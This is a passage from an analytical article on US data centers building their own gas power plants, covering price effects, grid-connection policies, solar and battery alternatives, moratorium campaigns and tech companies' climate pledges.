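On-site gas has a political advantage because developers can say it places no burden on the public grid. In February, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that tech companies began building their own plants after politicians, utilities and residents objected to the pressure data centers put on the grid. At the White House's urging, executives at Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI have agreed to pay for power plants and grid upgrades, according to *AI Data Centers Go Off the Grid*.

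Fripp's warning responds to this argument. About 60% of American households use gas for heating and cooking, so they compete with data centers for fuel even when they share no power lines. If the 345 million tonnes is all CO2 from burning gas, the US plants would use about 6.5 quadrillion Btu a year, nearly a fifth of the country's current gas consumption. If developers built only 48 to 75 GW, the share would be 5 to 9%. That is still a large new source of demand, although drillers would have several years to increase production.

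Fripp's colleagues at Energy Innovation had already argued in June that data centers would raise other people's costs by leaving the grid and burning gas (Rissman and Gimon, 2026, *Behind-the-meter data center gas plants will raise US energy bills*).

Higher gas prices also raise electricity prices. In wholesale markets, the most expensive plant needed at a given moment often sets the price for all the others, and that plant often burns gas. If gas rose by $1 per million Btu, fuel for an average combined-cycle plant would cost about $7.50 more per MWh, and everyone buying in that market would pay the increase whenever such a plant set the price. Food & Water Watch adds that off-grid plants can make local gas prices more volatile by buying pipeline capacity at short notice.

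Connecting the same data centers to the grid would also raise gas prices if the grid met the demand with gas. The average US gas plant emits 0.44 tonnes of CO2 per MWh, compared with about 0.52 for the planned on-site equipment, so it burns only about 15% less fuel per MWh. Households would be much better off only if new wind and solar power supplied a good part of the demand. Fripp is right that leaving the grid doesn't shield other customers, but the choice to power data centers with gas affects gas prices more than whether they connect to the grid.

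Off-grid data center developers also compete with utilities for equipment, and can usually outbid them. Food & Water Watch reports that prices charged by makers of power equipment and transformers rose 69% in the five years from 2021, compared with 18% in the previous five. Data centers can't have caused all of that increase, because the period includes the high inflation after the pandemic.

### Connecting data centers to the grid faster

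BloombergNEF mainly recommends speeding up grid connections so that fewer developers want their own plants. Its November report compares seven types of policy. Some remove weak applications from the queue, while others help grid operators process the stronger ones faster.

| Policy | How it works | What BloombergNEF found |
|---|---|---|
| Maturity requirements | Applicants have to meet basic criteria | Easy to introduce, but little evidence of faster connections |
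| Financial commitments | Applicants pay fees or deposits, or accept a minimum bill | Stronger evidence, especially from Ohio |
| Competitive processes | Applicants compete for scarce grid capacity | Only starting to emerge |
| Cluster studies | Planners assess a batch of applications together | No evidence of benefits yet from Texas's "Batch Zero" |
| Bring your own generation | Developers add power plants to the grid to offset their demand | Can speed up access, but may add gas plants |
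| Flexible connections | Data centers accept less power when the grid is short | Can speed up connections |
| Special economic zones | Governments favor sites near spare grid capacity | Can speed up permits |

BloombergNEF acknowledges that most of these policies are too new to show their effect on emissions or on how quickly data centers get connected. It makes a good case that faster connections would help in rich countries but has much less evidence about how to achieve them.

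Ohio Power Co.'s queue fell from more than 30 GW to 13 GW after it introduced a new tariff for large customers, which is the best evidence so far. If the utility could connect 1 GW a year, the last applicant's wait would fall from more than 30 years to 13. But a shorter queue does not necessarily mean faster connections, and the lines for the remaining 13 GW may still take years to build.

Some developers who left the queue may have turned to on-site gas. The Philadelphia Inquirer includes Ohio among the states with large off-grid projects, and Meta is building two private gas plants there. A tariff that requires customers to pay for grid capacity they may not use discourages speculators, but it also makes the grid less attractive to serious developers. It is unclear how much of the missing capacity was abandoned and how much moved off-grid.

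Places with competitive processes use different criteria to choose winners. Singapore requires data centers to serve national strategic objectives. Spain ranks applications by sustainability, while German grid operators give more weight to projects that are technically ready. None of the three considers how much a developer would pay, although the French utility Électricité de France does in its tender for sites. This may be a missed opportunity, because developers already pay a large premium for early power. If they could spend that money on a faster connection instead, some of it could go toward power lines. But auctions would favor the richest companies over other customers who need a connection.

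Cohen, Sylla and Choudhary of RMI, a US clean energy research group, made a similar recommendation in *The Case for Grid-Connected Data Centers* (2026), two weeks before BloombergNEF's report. They argue that grid power is cleaner, cheaper and "fast enough". They accept that long waits for grid connections give developers a powerful incentive to build their own plants, so their argument depends mostly on how quickly data centers can connect to the grid.

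The grid is fast enough if it can supply power by the time the data center is ready. The four largest tech companies take an average of 5.3 years to plan and build a data center, according to BloombergNEF. If a company applies for a connection at the start and gets it within five years, the wait doesn't delay opening. If it has to wait seven years, as some do in northern Virginia, the building could stand idle for almost two, and the company could lose around $17–20 billion in revenue per gigawatt. RMI's argument is therefore convincing where waits are moderate but weak in the most congested places, unless connections there become much faster.

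Food & Water Watch is skeptical of proposals for greener data centers. It describes many of them as the work of "industry-funded think tanks" and cites an RMI report as an example. The funding is a reason to check RMI's assumptions, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. A stronger objection is that the grid is short of power plants as well as connections. In a 2026 auction, PJM, the largest US grid operator, fell 6.8 GW short of the generating capacity it sought for 2028–29. Connecting data centers faster could make such a shortage worse unless they brought new generation with them or agreed to use less power at busy times.

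BloombergNEF warns that faster grid connections could increase fossil fuel use in emerging markets with coal-heavy grids, and in the United States they would cut emissions mainly after 2030.

### Solar, storage and flexible data centers

Energy Innovation's *Bring Your Own Power* recommends supplying data centers with clean power from "energy parks", where solar panels, wind turbines and batteries stand beside a data center and share its grid connection. The data center can use its own power when the grid is short of power and sell any surplus. Sharing a connection also saves money on transformers and other equipment. But an energy park still needs a grid connection, so developers would still face the wait that led them to on-site gas unless regulators let such projects connect sooner, as Energy Innovation proposes.

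*The Misguided Stampede to Build Gas Power Plants* (2026), by IEEFA, an energy research group that favors moving away from fossil fuels, says developers can complete wind and solar projects in 18 to 36 months because the equipment is readily available. The wait for a gas turbine is five to seven years, though developers can get engines sooner.

Land is the main obstacle to running a large data center on solar alone. Food & Water Watch calculates that a 1 GW data center would need nearly 20,000 acres of panels, about 31 square miles, not counting land for buildings and batteries. Amazon's planned site in Pecos County, Texas, is 8,000 acres, according to Insurance Journal's *Data Center Gas Plants to Boost US Power Emissions by 20%* (2026). Covering the whole site with panels would supply an average of about 0.4 GW, while the gas plant planned there has a capacity of around 7.5 GW.

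Pairing gas with solar takes much less land than relying on solar alone. If a 1 GW data center installed 1 GW of panels that ran at 25% of capacity over the year, the panels would need about 5,000 acres and supply a quarter of the site's electricity. The data center could use all their output immediately, so it wouldn't need batteries to store a surplus. If simple-cycle turbines supplied the rest, and operators switched some off during the day, annual emissions would fall from about 5.1 million tonnes to 3.8 million. MIT Technology Review also suggested this combination in November as a way to limit emissions.

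Batteries can save gas even at sites without solar panels. If a turbine fails, a battery can take over immediately while a spare starts up, so operators don't have to keep the spare running at low power. S&P Global (2026) reported in May that more data centers were installing batteries, partly because of grid bottlenecks.

S&P Global's *Data center power* (March 2026) found that an on-site combined-cycle gas plant outperformed solar panels with batteries. The finding is a fair challenge to plans to run data centers on solar and batteries alone, but it matters less for most of the projects now planned, because few developers can get combined-cycle turbines soon. Solar would probably compare better with engines and simple-cycle turbines, which burn more fuel. The report also noted that a company with its own plant takes on financial and reliability risks that a utility would normally carry.

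Energy Innovation's claim that clean power costs less comes from a study of the entire US grid. *Let the Sun In* (Pierpont, Fripp and Solomon, 2026) models two ways to meet a 21% rise in electricity demand by 2030. In the fossil-heavy scenario, government policy keeps old coal plants open and restricts new renewables. In the clean scenario, solar and wind keep growing at recent rates, and customers use power more efficiently.

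| | 2025 | 2030, fossil-heavy | 2030, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal generation (TWh) | 737 | 1,062 | 546 |
| Gas generation (TWh) | 1,807 | 1,888 | 1,454 |
| Solar generation (TWh) | 296 | 469 | 1,076 |
| Wind generation (TWh) | 464 | 630 | 786 |
| Yearly cost of meeting new demand ($ billion) | – | 29.7 | 24.6 |

The clean scenario saves $5.1 billion a year, or 17%. It saves $31.2 billion on fuel, but most of that goes toward new equipment and reducing demand. The result depends heavily on fuel prices. The net saving would disappear if the fuel savings were about a sixth smaller, and it would rise to $13.5 billion with a price spike like the one in 2022.

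The difference in emissions is proportionally much larger. If coal plants emit about 1 tonne of CO2 per MWh and gas plants 0.44, the clean scenario would emit roughly 700 million tonnes a year less than the fossil-heavy one, which is twice BloombergNEF's total for the on-site plants. Some of that difference comes from how fossil-heavy the first scenario is, but the difference suggests that decisions about the public grid could matter more for the climate than whether data centers join it.

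The study doesn't model off-grid data centers, so it doesn't show that a developer could replace an on-site gas plant with renewables at lower cost. Its scenario also requires the United States to increase its solar capacity from 148 to 500 GW in five years, about 70 GW a year. Rhodium Group's modeling is less optimistic and finds that grid backlogs leave little time to add many unplanned power plants by 2030. Both studies' cost estimates could be right even though they differ on how much developers can build.

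A more immediate option is for data centers to use less grid power at busy times. Energy Innovation cites a Duke University study that found the US grid could supply about 100 GW of new data centers without new plants for peak demand, if those data centers cut their annual electricity use by 0.5% during peak hours. They could do this by using no grid power for about 44 hours a year, or a quarter less for 175 hours. For comparison, BloombergNEF expects US data center capacity to grow by 76 GW between 2030 and 2035.

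Many data centers could accept such cuts by shifting some computing to another time or site, using batteries, or running their own gas generators for those hours. A gas plant that ran for only 44 hours a year would emit about 0.5% as much as it would running at full power all year. But the Duke result concerns the supply of power at peak times, and many sites would still have to wait for new lines and transformers.

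### Pauses and outright opposition

Food & Water Watch rejects both on-site gas and most proposals for cleaner data centers. It argues that the US energy system can't support such rapid growth in demand and that renewable electricity should go to people who need it more. On this view, a data center that buys solar power may take it from other customers, who then burn more fossil fuel.

This is a reasonable concern where developers would have built the solar farm anyway. But some of the evidence Food & Water Watch offers is weak. It relies on a study of Bitcoin mining for its claim that data centers increase emissions even when they lead to more renewables. It also says that large US data centers use electricity with 52% higher emissions per unit than the grid average, citing what seems to be an early version of the Harvard study published in November. The published figures work out to 0.31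 tonnes of CO2 per MWh, slightly below the US average. Food & Water Watch made its claim in August, before the final figures were published, and the claim now looks out of date.

Opposition to data centers spread in Europe and the United States in the weeks around BloombergNEF's report, though neither campaign described here was a response to its figures. Beyond Fossil Fuels' *Data centres and AI at COP31* (2026) announced that local groups in many European countries would demonstrate on 6 and 7 November for an immediate moratorium on large data centers. In the United States, according to EconoTimes, Veterans for Public Lands asked the Interior Department to pause data center projects on federal land and wants the new Congress to advance a moratorium bill within its first 100 days.

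In 2025 the Center for Biological Diversity, a US conservation group, proposed stricter conditions under which regulators would judge data centers by the public interest and require renewable generation on site. Solar panels need so much land that requiring fully renewable on-site power would effectively ban large data centers in many places. A requirement to generate a quarter of the power from renewables on site would be much easier to meet where land is available.

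People who live near the plants often object for reasons other than climate. For *Data centers are building their own gas power plants in Texas*, Floodlight interviewed a woman near New Braunfels whose home faces the site of a planned data center and gas plant. The developers are CloudBurst, an AI startup, and Energy Transfer, a pipeline company with an interest in selling more gas. She expected the project to destroy the area's dark skies and quiet. Connecting the data center to the grid would remove the power plant but leave much of what neighbors like her dislike.

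The most consequential pause may be in Texas, where developers plan many of the on-site plants. Insurance Journal reported in August that Governor Greg Abbott had recently announced a pause in data center approvals. Texas had been known for welcoming such projects, so opposition is no longer limited to states with strict environmental rules. Nationally, developers have still kept announcing plants, and BloombergNEF's US count grew by 39 GW between August and November.

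Critics of a moratorium usually argue that developers will build elsewhere. That is likely if only one state acts, but less likely if many do, because large data centers need land, water, fiber-optic cables and a lot of power. A temporary pause could still reduce emissions from on-site gas if regulators used it to speed up grid connections, but otherwise developers would return with the same plans.

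### Company climate pledges

The largest technology companies made their main climate promises before the AI boom. Microsoft said in 2020 it would be carbon negative by 2030, meaning it would remove more CO2 from the air than it emitted. Google and Meta aimed for net-zero emissions by 2030, and Amazon by 2040. Day and Chediak wrote in August that on-site gas would make such goals harder to meet.

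Meta has gone furthest in questioning its own goal. Its 2026 sustainability report showed emissions 45% higher than the year before, as Newsroom America reported on 25 November, citing MIT Technology Review. Meta said it was "reevaluating" its 2030 target but did not explain how or when it would decide. Most of the gas plants planned for its data centers had probably not opened in the year the report covers, so they are likely to add to later totals. Meta also said it would consider options including its own on-site generation when the grid couldn't deliver power in time.

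Microsoft's goal of being carbon negative is hard to reconcile with its gas contract in Texas. Food & Water Watch points out that the company has agreed to buy power for 20 years from a 2.67 GW plant that Chevron is building. The plant would emit 5.6 million tonnes a year at BloombergNEF's average rate, or about 12 million at the maximum rate in the Texas permit filings. Microsoft could still be carbon negative if it paid to remove at least as much CO2. Removing 5.6 million tonnes a year would cost $560 million at $100 a tonne, which is a low price for permanent removal. Microsoft could afford that, but the permanent removal industry has never delivered close to that many tonnes in a year.

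Amazon has another decade to meet its target, but it has a larger potential source of emissions. A 7.5 GW plant in Pecos County would emit about 16 million tonnes a year at BloombergNEF's average rate, and its permit appears to allow around 30 million. Amazon reported total emissions of roughly 68 million tonnes for 2024, so the plant could increase that total by about a quarter to almost half.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported smaller increases in emissions than Meta. Borenstein and McDermott cite a report in which the campaign group Climate Action Against Disinformation found that the biggest tech companies' electricity use rose by 240% between 2022 and 2025, to 3.4 times its earlier level. Even if the companies had halved their emissions per unit of electricity, their total emissions from electricity would have risen by 70%.

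The on-site plants' effect on these pledges will also depend on who owns them. A company that burns gas in its own turbines reports the CO2 as direct emissions. If another firm owns the plant, as with Chevron's in Texas, the customer generally reports the CO2 as emissions from purchased electricity. Tech companies have long used renewable energy contracts and certificates to lower those reported emissions, so the owners of two data centers with identical gas plants could report quite different totals.
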